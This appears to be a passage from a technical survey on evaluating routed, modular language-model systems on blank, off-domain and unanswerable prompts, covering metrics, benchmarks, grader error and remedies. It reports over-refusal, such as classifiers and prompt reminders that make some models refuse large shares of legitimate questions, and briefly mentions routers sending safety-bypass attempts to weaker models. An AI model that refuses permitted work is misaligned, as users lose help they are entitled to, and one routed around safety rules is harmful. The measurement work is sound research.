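### Declaring the right behaviour in advance

For a legal question, a tester can name the right expert and check the answer. An empty prompt has no right expert and no right answer, so the developer has to declare the desired behaviour before the test. For a chat assistant, the declaration might look like this:

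| Input | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Asks what the user wants | Writes about a subject or invents a question |
| Topic-neutral | Asks the user to continue | Picks a subject |
| Content missing | Asks for the missing material | Makes the material up |
| Off-domain | Answers correctly, or passes the question to another expert | Switches to the expert's own subject, or refuses when another expert could answer |
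| In-domain | Answers correctly | Refuses or answers wrongly |

For base models, the developer might instead allow any coherent continuation of an empty prompt.

Refusals and clarifying questions need separate labels. "I can't help with that" and "What would you like help with?" both avoid drift, but only the question helps someone who pressed Enter too early. *Abstain-R1* (2026) is one of the few projects to score refusals and the clarifications that follow them separately, and it notes that earlier benchmarks lack the labels needed to judge clarifications.

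### Rates and distances

Three of the measures are the shares of replies that show topic drift (the *topic-drift rate*), contain an invented question (the *invented-question rate*) or abstain (the *abstention rate*). One reply can count towards both drift and invented questions, so the rates don't have to add up to 100%.

The tester measures the effect of specialisation by subtracting the seed's rate from the expert's. If a chemistry expert writes about chemistry in 62% of its replies to empty prompts and the seed does so in 4%, the difference is 58 percentage points.

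That figure covers only one subject. To compare the whole mix of subjects, a tester can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Kwon and Zou used to compare models, between the expert and its seed. But two samples from the same model will also differ by chance. With *K* subjects and *n* replies in each sample, the expected divergence between them is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JS}]\approx\frac{K-1}{4n\ln 2}$$

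With 300 replies and the 123 categories that Kwon and Zou found, this comes to about 0.15, more than twice the divergence between their two GPT-OSS models. The approximation is rough when many subjects have only a few replies, but the problem remains. Grouping the subjects into ten broad domains reduces the expected value to about 0.01. A tester can also estimate the noise at that sample size directly by splitting the seed's replies into two halves and comparing them.

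### Loss against the best available expert

For prompts with a reference answer, the tester can compare the chosen expert with the best one in the system. The difference is often called *regret*:

$$\text{regret}(x)=L_{\text{chosen}}(x)-\min_j L_j(x)$$

Here *L* is the loss per token on the reference answer, given the prompt. Including the prompt in the loss would reward experts for predicting the user's wording.

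Regret should be reported separately for each domain. When Kumaresan's router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil expert, the two experts' perplexities gave a regret of ln 41.5 − ln 7.7 ≈ 1.68. If the router chose perfectly for the other three domains, the average regret across all four would be only 0.42. The system still beat its best single expert by 6.1%, so a reader who saw only the overall result could have missed the failure.

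Comparisons within a system can also look better when the system gets worse. When Kumaresan trained experts from mismatched stages of the seed model, the combined system's advantage over its best expert rose from 3.6% to 5.6%, but its loss also rose, from 2.015 to 2.036. The advantage grew only because the individual experts deteriorated more than the combined system did. Regret has the same weakness, so testers should also report the loss relative to the seed.

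Like perplexity, these loss figures can't show whether an expert would change the subject in its own reply. Regret is also undefined for an empty prompt, which has no reference answer, so the tester can only compare how often each expert shows the declared behaviour.

### Whether the router's confidence is informative

A router's confidence is useful as a warning if it is lower for bad assignments than for good ones. The usual measure is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC:

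$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{good}}>c_{\text{bad}})+\tfrac12P(c_{\text{good}}=c_{\text{bad}})$$

where *c* is the router's confidence in a randomly chosen good or bad assignment. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) uses AUROC to compare routers on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks.

In Kumaresan's results, for example, two correct Yoruba assignments had higher weights than the one wrong assignment, and three correct patent assignments had lower weights, so the AUROC is 2/5, or 0.4. These six cases come from two experiments and are far too few to judge a router.

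Before calculating an AUROC, the tester has to decide what counts as a good assignment, for example one with a regret below 0.05. A regret threshold doesn't work for empty prompts, because their regret is undefined. The tester can instead check whether the router is less confident about empty prompts than about in-domain ones. Most routers will return identical weights each time they receive the same blank message, so the tester can vary the spaces, punctuation and script.

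### Splitting failures between the router and the experts

Suppose the router picks one expert for each prompt. Let *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that expert *j* fails on input *x*, and *w<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) the probability that the router picks that expert. The expected failure rate and the lowest rate that any router could achieve with the same experts are

$$F=\operatorname*{mean}_x\sum_j w_j(x)f_j(x),\qquad F_{\min}=\operatorname*{mean}_x\min_j f_j(x)$$

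*F*<sub>min</sub> is the experts' part of the failure rate, and *F* − *F*<sub>min</sub> is the router's part.

In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 inputs without usable content to a system with a chemistry expert, a legal expert and a general fallback. Each expert's failure rate does not vary across these inputs.

| Expert | Failure rate when tested alone | Inputs received from the router | Expected failures |
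|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 70% | 600 | 420 |
| Law | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| General fallback | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 490 |

The expected failure rate is 49%. Sending everything to the fallback would reduce it to 10%, so the experts account for 10 percentage points and the router for 39. If the system fails on 52% of the inputs, the extra 3 points could be chance or a fault in the surrounding software, such as a missed stop marker.

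The split is very different without the fallback. If the router sends 800 inputs to the chemistry expert and 200 to the legal expert, the expected failure rate is 64%. The best possible router would send every input to the legal expert, and 40% would still fail. The experts now account for 40 points of the failure rate and the router for 24, so most of the problem is missing coverage.

This calculation can overstate how many failures the router causes if the tester draws too few replies from each expert. For example, if three experts each fail independently half the time on every input, no router can bring the failure rate below 50%. But if the tester draws only one reply from each expert, all three fail on just 12.5% of the inputs. If the tester then treats any success as the choice the router should have made, the router appears responsible for 37.5 percentage points of failure that it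 could not have prevented.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own comparison of routers, none of which beat the best single model on unfamiliar data. The replies that researchers happen to sample may affect whether another model succeeds where the best one fails, which the paper describes as a limitation of the wider literature. To avoid this, a tester can use half of the replies to identify the best expert for each input and the other half to calculate that expert's failure rate.

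The formula also assumes that one expert generates the whole reply. If a system blends the experts' predictions, its reply may be unlike any single expert's output. In that case, the tester can compare the normal system with versions that give one expert all the weight.

### How many samples are enough

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

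$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system with no failures in 300 trials could still fail on about 1 in 100 blank messages. G. and Lindsey's 50 answers per prompt were enough to compare the most common topics, but a test of that size could miss a failure that occurs 5% of the time.

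Comparing two rates takes more samples than many people expect. If an expert drifts in 12% of 300 replies and its seed in 8% of 300, the difference is 4 percentage points with a margin of error of nearly 5.

The bound also assumes independent trials. Three hundred replies to one prompt describe only that prompt, and ten replies to each of 30 prompts are worth less than single replies to 300 prompts. If *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the effective sample size is approximately

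$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, ten replies to each of 30 prompts give about as much information as 81 independent replies. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate across prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 3.6%.

The full test is still feasible. A system with five experts has seven sources to sample from: the experts, the seed and the whole system. Testing each on six kinds of input, with and without the template, makes 84 combinations. At 300 replies each, that comes to 25,200 replies, a tenth of the number Kwon and Zou generated.

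### Benchmarks for off-topic and unanswerable questions

Existing benchmarks cover parts of this test. For OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues used system prompts to turn each model into 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 factual questions outside it. Lei and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the outside questions to look relevant to the assistant's job. They tested 20 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English.

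The overall score is the harmonic mean of *A*, the share of relevant questions accepted, and *R*, the average refusal rate on plain and disguised outside questions:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

| Model, in English | Relevant questions accepted | Plain outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
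| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

The choice of score matters because outside questions vastly outnumber relevant ones. An assistant that refused everything would make the right decision on 99.3% of the English questions, but its harmonic mean would be zero.

OffTopicEval contains no empty prompts and no router. Its assistants are general models with written restrictions, so their scores don't measure the effect of training on one domain. The benchmark also counts refusal as the right response to every outside question, whereas a modular system may have another expert that can answer.

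In *ELOQ*, Peng, Nian and colleagues (2024) looked at questions that seem to fit a document but have no answer in it. A language model listed the claims in each of 2,000 news articles, then guessed replacements for some of them without seeing the article. The model discarded guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into about 10,000 questions. A reply passed if it pointed out that the article didn't contain the answer.

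With ordinary instructions, pass rates ranged from 13.9% for GPT-3.5 to 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. Prompting the Llama model to reason step by step raised its rate to 92.0%. Peng and colleagues attribute such gains to larger models' reasoning ability and knowledge, but the prompt also included an instruction to say when the question couldn't be answered from the document, which alone could explain much of the improvement.

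In ELOQ, "out of scope" means outside a document, not outside an expert's training, and every prompt has a clear subject. But the same method could produce questions that lie just outside an expert's domain. These would test a router harder than clearly unrelated questions, such as a landlord question sent to a chemistry expert.

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is broader and combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing background or unclear intent. They tested 20 models and measured *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They also measured *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, to detect models that abstained too often.

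| Model | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 44% |

These models are old, but comparing their versions is useful for designing a test. Reasoning training reduced recall by 20 and 28 percentage points, so an expert's training method could matter as well as its subject. Question format may matter too. When the background was missing, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of open-ended school mathematics questions but only 53% of multiple-choice science questions. A list of options may encourage a model to guess, although the subjects and difficulty also differed.

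AbstentionBench covers only general models and has no category for blank messages. It also mixes answerable and unanswerable questions without always matching them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a paired design to measure both excessive and insufficient abstention. For a legal expert model, a suitable pair would be "Summarise this contract" with and without the contract.

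### Tests of modular systems and routers

The closest test of a modular system is in *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which studies an assistant for online merchants. A general model passes requests to fine-tuned specialists. *EARS* divides the requests a specialist shouldn't attempt into four groups: ambiguous requests, missing information, unsupported functions, and requests meant for another specialist.

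The specialists gave acceptable output on 68.5% of 4,000 test requests, and on 78.9% after training on examples of abstention. Nearly all of the improvement came from the specialist that selects groups of customers, whose share of outputs with the right meaning rose from 61.9% to 82.7%. The business analytics specialist's share stayed at 75%, but fewer than 2% of its requests seemed to need abstention. The average therefore depends heavily on how many requests each specialist receives.

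Human reviewers then checked 2,000 real requests. The trained specialists made the right decision about whether to abstain 93% of the time, but caught only 70% of the requests on which they should have abstained. When they did abstain, they were right 93% of the time. Together, these figures imply that about a fifth of the requests called for abstention. The 93% overall accuracy is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a specialist that never abstained would have been right about 80% of the time.

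A blank message would presumably count as ambiguous in this scheme, but the main results don't report blank messages separately. They also don't compare several specialists on the same request, and a tester would need that comparison to separate the failures as described above.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, lists four router benchmarks: RouterBench, RouterEval, LLMRouterBench and RouterArena. They compare routers mainly by how well the selected models perform on tasks, so they are poorly suited to blank messages, which contain no task. The survey also describes a newer benchmark covering privacy and safety, in which some routers sent attempts to bypass safety rules to weaker, less safe models because of the prompts' category.

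### Errors in automatic grading

Testers with thousands of replies will usually need a language model to label them, and different grading instructions can produce opposite labels for the same reply. If a model notes that a question is ambiguous and then answers each interpretation, a grader following AbstentionBench's instructions may count the reply as abstention, but one following ELOQ's must fail any reply that attempts an answer, even if it later acknowledges the problem. Abstention rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

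Grading errors also distort the rates themselves. If a grader detects a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *e* of the others, the observed rate *o* and the true rate *r* are related by

$$o=sr+e(1-r),\qquad r=\frac{o-e}{s-e}$$

AbstentionBench's grader had 88% accuracy, 86% precision and 83% recall against human labels, which implies that it wrongly labelled about 9% of non-abstentions as abstentions. At these error rates, it would report an abstention rate of about 9% for a model that never abstained and 83% for one that always did. A reported rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 56%.

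This correction works reasonably well for common outcomes but not for rare ones. If an expert drifts in 1% of its replies and the grader wrongly flags 5%, most of the flagged replies are false alarms. People then need to read every flagged reply, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the grader missed.

Adding worked examples to the grader's instructions and combining several judgements can both reduce the errors. Peng and colleagues' grader was 87.6% accurate without worked examples and 97.3% accurate with them. Taking the majority of three judgements raised this to 98.2%, or two errors in 113 replies. Xie and colleagues required four graders to agree, which raised precision from 90.5% for the best single grader to 96.2%. Recall fell from 90.4% to 89.8%, and the cost was about 20 times as high.

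AbstentionBench's grader received a label stating whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced its judgement. In a test of a modular system, the grader shouldn't be shown whether the seed or an expert wrote a reply. It should be shown the exact input, with a clear boundary before the output, because otherwise it can't distinguish a question the user asked from one the model invented.

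## What reduces these failures, and what does each remedy cost?

A few lines of code can stop a blank message before it reaches a router or an expert. The other remedies require extra training or computation, or they reject some valid questions. Researchers have mostly tested them on off-domain questions, so their effect on empty prompts must be inferred from how they work.

### Checking the input first

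The check for empty prompts should run on the user's text before the software adds a chat template, because the template adds tokens even when the user has written nothing. The check deletes spaces, invisible characters and punctuation. If nothing remains, the program replies "What would you like help with?" without running a model. The program can also confirm that the finished input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which would catch the unclosed user turns that lead a model to write the user's question.

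This takes almost no computation, but a careless rule will interrupt people. A lone "?" mid-conversation may mean "please explain", and a message with an attached file may need no text. The rule is safest on a first message with no attachment. A program that keeps only the letters *a* to *z* would also treat a question in Tamil as blank.

The rule misses "Actually,", which contains letters, and "Summarise this" with nothing attached. A length limit wouldn't help, because "Define entropy" is just as short but clear. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that can answer, ask a question or abstain. When it abstains, fixed rules choose the reason before the language model runs. One possible reason is that the query is too vague and contains no known variable. The model then writes the refusal, and the program replaces it with a stock sentence if it is shorter than 20 characters.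 Such rules depend on a knowledge base that lists what a question must specify, which a developer could write for drug doses but hardly for a general assistant.

### Adding a fallback to the router

A router that always picks the highest-scoring expert can't reject a prompt. Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, added a general service as a fallback. Their router scores a query *q* against a short description of each of *K* specialists, then calculates how far the best score stands out from the middle one:

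$$g(q)=\max_i s_i(q)-\operatorname{median}_i s_i(q)$$

The best specialist gets the query only if this gap exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the general service answers.

Whether the gap detects an unfamiliar prompt depends on the kind of score. In the earlier example with two cluster centres, the gap in squared distance is the same for the prompts at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 50). Some of the ADAPT routers use *cosine similarity*, which compares directions. With that score, the gap falls from 1 for the first prompt to 0.002 for the second.

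The right threshold also depends on the number of specialists. With more descriptions to match, an irrelevant query has more chances to resemble one of them by luck. If the scores were independent and bell-shaped, the best of three would lie on average 0.85 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of 14 would lie 1.70 above it. Srun and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open, but they found that the gaps for off-topic queries grew roughly with the logarithm of *K* in all 14 scoring models they tested. They therefore set the threshold to

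$$T(K)=c_0+c_1\ln K$$

and fitted the two constants for each scoring model on 100 off-topic queries. The fit aims at the 90th percentile of the off-topic gaps, so about one off-topic query in ten should still reach a specialist. A threshold fixed for three specialists would let more through each time someone added another. Developers can add a specialist by writing a description, without retraining the scoring model.

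In the main test, each specialist represented one exam subject, such as anatomy or astronomy, and 300 off-topic queries were banking and everyday requests. The researchers also tested language models as routers, which received all the descriptions and could answer "-1" if none fitted.

| Router | Accuracy with 3 specialists | Accuracy with 14 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B with the gap rule | 97.5% | 81.4% |
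| Qwen2.5 32B with a "-1" option | 88.7% | 79.8% |

With eight or more specialists, the most accurate router was another language model, Qwen3 32B, but it beat the best scoring model of 8 billion parameters by only 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points. It also uses more computation because it has to generate text for every request.

Overall accuracy is a weaker measure of rejection as the pool grows. Half of the test queries were off-topic with three specialists, but only 300 of 1,700 were with 14, so a router that never used the fallback could have scored 82% on the larger test. The off-topic queries were also real requests rather than blank messages. A given scoring model always produces the same gap for a blank message, so a developer can calculate it once and see whether it falls below the threshold.

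The fallback itself must be able to respond sensibly. Given a blank message, a seed model without chat training will just produce a document on some other subject.

A router can also learn from results when to avoid a specialist. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trained a small language model with rewards for the quality of the documents that the chosen agent retrieved. The router learned to send some queries to a general agent even though a specialised agent matched their topic, and on those queries it got better results than two larger models that routed by topic. The comparison covers only these redirected queries, so it can't show which failures the router missed.

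### What a threshold trades away

A higher threshold catches more off-topic prompts but also needlessly sends more in-domain prompts to the fallback. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 prompts reach a router and 50 are off-topic. The gaps follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, and the in-domain average is two standard deviations higher.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the off-topic average | Off-topic prompts that reach an expert | In-domain prompts sent to the fallback |
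|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 151 |
| 1.28 (the 90th percentile) | 5 | 224 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 475 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 causes about 12 needless fallbacks for each failure it prevents, mainly because in-domain prompts are so much more common. If *q* is the off-topic share, the expected cost per prompt is

$$C(t)=q\,c_{\text{miss}}\,P(g_{\text{off}}>t)+(1-q)\,c_{\text{fallback}}\,P(g_{\text{in}}\le t)$$

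where *c*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of sending an off-topic prompt to an expert and *c*<sub>fallback</sub> the cost of a needless fallback.

A needless fallback to the seed model does much more harm for some experts than for others. When Kumaresan combined three languages with Python code, the seed model had a perplexity of 8.2 on code and the code expert 8.1, so falling back would lose almost nothing. On Yoruba, the seed model had a perplexity of 41.9 and the expert 7.7. A single threshold for all four experts would ignore this difference, and a developer might reasonably set a stricter one for code.

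### Absolute tests for unfamiliar input

The gap rule still compares experts with one another. An absolute test checks whether the prompt falls within the best expert's normal range. In the two-centre example, the test could set a limit of 1 on the squared distance to the nearest centre. It would then accept the prompt at (0.1, 0), where the squared distance is 0.81, and reject the one at (0.1, 0.995), where it is 1.80.

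That test can fail on an empty prompt. Suppose the cluster router scales every document's vector to a length of 1 but leaves the empty prompt's vector as all zeros. If a cluster's centre has a squared length of 0.10, the documents in that cluster lie at an average squared distance of 0.90 from it, but the empty prompt lies at only 0.10. An upper limit on distance would therefore accept the empty prompt as an unusually good match.

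Other absolute tests measure how strongly the input activates an expert. They suit experts built as *adapters*, small sets of parameters added to a shared model. For a layer with input *x*, the adapter adds *BAx* to the layer's output, where *A* and *B* are small matrices. *SEQR* (2025) reports that inputs resembling an adapter's training data tend to produce larger activations, which justifies routing to the adapter with the largest ‖*BAx*‖. Requiring a minimum ‖*BAx*‖ would turn this ranking into a test that can reject every adapter.

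*Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) applies such a limit, based on the normal range of adapter activity for mathematics and for code. German and Spanish text scored 2.28 and 2.32 on a measure of deviation with a cutoff of 2.0, so the system rejected both. It accepted four new mathematics and code datasets and matched each with the right subject. However, the test covered only two off-domain datasets, both rejected by narrow margins, and each decision used 100 examples, whereas a router usually has only one prompt. After a rejection, the system trained a new adapter, which doesn't help a user who is waiting for an answer.

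*LoRAtorio* (2025) instead compares the model's outputs with and without the adapter. If an input lies outside the directions the adapter responds to, *Ax* is close to zero and the two outputs are nearly the same, so high similarity suggests that the input is off-domain.

Empty prompts could mislead both kinds of test. The first position in a sequence has such abnormally large activations that Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, excluded it from a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A zero-length prompt without a template has no other position. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that a narrowly trained model differs from its seed model on the opening tokens of unrelated text, so comparing the two could make an empty prompt look in-domain.

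### Combining experts

If the router can't pick one expert with confidence, the system can run several and blend their predictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that two to four cluster-trained experts predicted text about as well as all of them, and occasionally slightly better. They suspect that experts on unrelated clusters interfere with the prediction. Even with 128 experts, the best four, with 3.1% of the parameters, were enough. Computation grows with the number of active experts, but they can run in parallel, so the delay stays close to that of a single expert.

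When Kumaresan averaged three specialists equally, without a trained router, the result was 1.2% worse than the best single specialist. With a trained router, it was 7.7% better. Using only the specialist that the router ranked first gave the same gain as a weighted blend, because the router already put nearly all the weight on one specialist.

Image models show a larger penalty. In *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*, Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied eight image generators, each trained on a separate cluster of pictures. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better. The score was 22.6 with the router's two highest-ranked experts and 47.9 with all eight, even though the router still weighted them.

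They attribute this to experts working on images unlike their training data, so that the average of their predictions "points toward an incoherent compromise". As evidence, they found that images made with all eight experts differed more from the two-expert versions when the experts disagreed more. They also report that the selected experts' predictions were closer to the blended prediction than the other experts' were, but this is weak evidence because the blend consisted only of the selected experts' predictions.

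The text and image results are more consistent than they first appear. At the low temperature that Gururangan's team preferred, distant experts get very little weight, so leaving them active does little harm. At a higher temperature, which gave distant experts more weight, the combined system did worse than a single model. An image generator also averages whole directions of change, while a language model that averages probabilities still picks a next word that is plausible under at least one expert.

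For an empty prompt, blending can't supply an ability that no expert has. If the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule and samples from the blended probabilities, its failure rate is the average of the experts' rates, weighted by their starting weights. If the chemistry expert drifts in 70% of its replies and the legal expert in 40%, a blend that starts with equal weights drifts in 55%.

Combining experts may be more useful for an off-domain prompt that several experts partly cover. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) removed the adapter trained for a task and combined three others, which sometimes did better than the removed adapter. But the router found related adapters using a set of examples from the new task, which a user with a single question would not have.

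### Mixing general data into an expert's training

During training, developers can reduce an expert's tendency to return to its own subject. Adding general text to the specialised documents weakens the traces of the subject inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also reports drawbacks that differed between models. In Llama 3.2 1B, one general document for every ten specialised ones removed the detectable trace, but the model also learned the intended facts less well. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B needed more general text, but they lost less of what they were meant to learn. The highest ratio, two general documents for each specialised one, triples the amount of training text.

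Training on fewer specialised documents also weakened the traces, but again the models learned less. These experiments taught models false facts, and nobody measured how often the models wrote about those facts when given an empty prompt.

The most extreme form of mixing is to train one model on all the data. Kumaresan did this with the same total number of training steps as the three specialists had received. The single model's average loss was 2.229, against 2.218 for the routed specialists. It was worse on code and science but better on fiction, where its loss was 2.083 compared with 2.219. It also needs a third of the computation at run time and has no router that could misdirect a prompt. However, someone must gather all the data in one place, which many modular systems are designed to avoid.

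### Teaching an expert to stay in scope

Yunis and colleagues compared several ways to make a chat model accept some tasks and refuse others. A *system prompt* stated which tasks were allowed. *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model to write "I cannot answer that" after off-topic requests, and *preference training* trained it to favour that reply over a real answer. *Circuit breakers* changed the model's internal representation of off-topic requests so much that normal generation broke down. A separate classifier used the unmodified model's internal activity to decide whether to accept the request.

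The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and sentiment analysis.

| Method | In-scope requests refused | Off-topic requests refused, kinds used in training | Off-topic requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
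| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Separate classifier | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost never refused a good request, but it caught fewer new kinds of off-topic request than the system prompt did alone. The classifier caught most of the new kinds but refused nearly a fifth of the good requests. The results varied by more than 20 percentage points in places, so small differences mean little. When the allowed tasks were mathematics and programming instead, the classifier refused only 4% of good requests and still caught 93% of the new kinds.

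Variety in the refused examples mattered more than their number. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, and supervised fine-tuning improved greatly when the examples covered more kinds of task. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a classifier when varied examples are available and circuit breakers when they are not, but warn that circuit breakers are hard to tune. Blank messages are easy to add to such a training set, and a model never trained on one may treat it as a new kind of request.

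"I cannot answer that" is still a poor reply to a blank message, and in a modular system it hides the fact that another expert could help. In the assistant for online merchants that Xie and colleagues studied, a specialist that abstains instead returns a category and a short reason to the general model in charge, which can ask the user a question, try another specialist or answer itself. For a misrouted request, the reason includes the name of the specialist that should have received it.

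The improvement reported earlier took a fair amount of work. Two annotators labelled each of 1,202 requests, and a third settled disagreements. The team used these labels to calibrate automatic judges, then trained 32-billion-parameter specialists on 13,853 examples, of which 1,086 (about 8%) called for abstention. The rest were requests the specialists could handle, included so that they wouldn't learn to refuse too often.

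Developers could train a chemistry expert on a similar mixture, pairing blank messages with "What would you like help with?" and legal questions with a request to reroute. They would have to keep the rerouting examples up to date, because the right destination changes whenever they add or remove an expert.

### Adding a reminder to the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can add text after the user's message. Lei and colleagues tested two such additions on OffTopicEval's single-purpose assistants. *P-ground* is an instruction to forget the text above, concentrate on the system prompt and then respond appropriately. *Q-ground* is an instruction to rewrite the user's question in its shortest form and then respond to it, which can remove wording that disguises an off-topic question.

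The score below is the benchmark's balance between accepting relevant questions and refusing others.

| Model, in English | Score alone | Score with Q-ground | Score with P-ground | Relevant questions accepted: alone | With Q-ground | With P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 54 | 77 | 95 | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65 | 83 | 92 | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Phi-4 15B | 72 | 89 | 87 | 95% | 91% | 84% |
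| GPT-5 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 84 | 71 | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 64 | 58 | 51 | 74% | 93% | 37% |

P-ground, a one-sentence reminder, raised Llama's score by 41 points. But it also made Gemini Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of the questions it should have answered, and Gemma over 60%. The effect also depends on language. With P-ground, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model accepted slightly more of the relevant questions in English, but the share it accepted fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A developer would need to test the reminder on each model and language before using it.

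Lei and colleagues also tried *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity. It raised the scores of six small assistants by 2.6 to 17.1 points, but each needed its own search for the best layer and strength.

Neither reminder works unchanged on a blank message. P-ground could help only if the system prompt includes instructions for blank messages. Q-ground requires the model to write a shorter version of a question that doesn't exist, and the model might invent one. The reminder also adds text to an otherwise empty turn, so an input check has to run first.

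### Checking the output against the domain

Refusal training and reminders offer no guarantee, because a cleverly worded prompt may get past them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents VALID, a method that limits the probability of any given off-topic response, whatever the prompt. It uses a capable main model *L* and a small guide model *G* trained from scratch on text from the domain.

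The main model writes a response *y* of *N* tokens to the prompt *x*. VALID accepts the response if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$$

and otherwise asks the main model for another, up to *T* times. If it rejects them all, the system abstains. The number *k* sets how much likelier the response may be under the main model than under the guide, per token.

The guarantee follows from this rule. VALID can return *y* only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup>*G*(*y*), so each attempt returns *y* with at most that probability. With *T* attempts, the probability that the whole system *M* returns *y* is therefore bounded:

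$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so changing the prompt can't raise it. For example, if *k* = 2, the system gets one attempt, and each token of a ten-token off-topic response has a 1% probability under the guide, then the probability of returning that response is at most (4 × 0.01)<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>−14</sup>.

The bound applies to each response separately. If 1,000 different off-topic answers each have a bound of 10<sup>−5</sup>, their combined bound is 1%. Emde and colleagues couldn't add up the bounds for every possible off-topic answer, so they report the highest bound in a test set.

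Stricter bounds lead to more refusals. In a medical system with an 8-billion-parameter main model and a guide of 184 million parameters, a bound of 10<sup>−5</sup> meant rejecting 15% of good medical responses. The researchers also counted how many questions in a medical benchmark the main model answered correctly without VALID rejecting the reference answer:

| Highest allowed probability of an off-topic response | Benchmark score |
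|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 66.7% |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 47.7% |

Allowing more attempts recovers some of the rejected answers, but it takes longer and loosens the bound in proportion to *T*, the number of attempts allowed. The guide also takes extra compute to train and run, though a small guide can recognise the domain well enough even if it writes poorly.

#### Why an unrequested chemistry answer passes

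The guide never receives the prompt, which makes the guarantee possible but also means that its probabilities can't reflect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year." The guide assigns this answer the same probability whether the question is about tax reports or "How often should I shower?" They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that the word "shower" would lower the probability the guide assigns.

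That repair can't help with a blank message, which has no subject to repeat. Suppose a chemistry expert is the main model and the guide has trained on the same cluster of papers. The expert responds to an empty prompt with the opening of a chemistry paper, giving each token a probability of 20% on average, and the guide gives each one 10%. The ratio is 2 per token, and with *k* = 2, VALID allows a ratio of up to 4, so the text passes.

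VALID might reject a better reply, such as a clarifying question. If the expert gives each token of "What would you like help with?" a probability of 50% and the guide, trained only on papers, gives each one 0.1%, the ratio is 500 per token and VALID rejects the question. Developers could avoid this by adding clarifying questions to the guide's training text, but VALID would still accept an unrequested paper.

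VALID has the same weakness on off-domain prompts. If someone asks the chemistry expert about a rental deposit, VALID would tend to block a correct answer about tenancy law and accept a paragraph about copper deposits. Restricting answers to one domain is useful for a public medical assistant, but VALID does this regardless of what the user asked.

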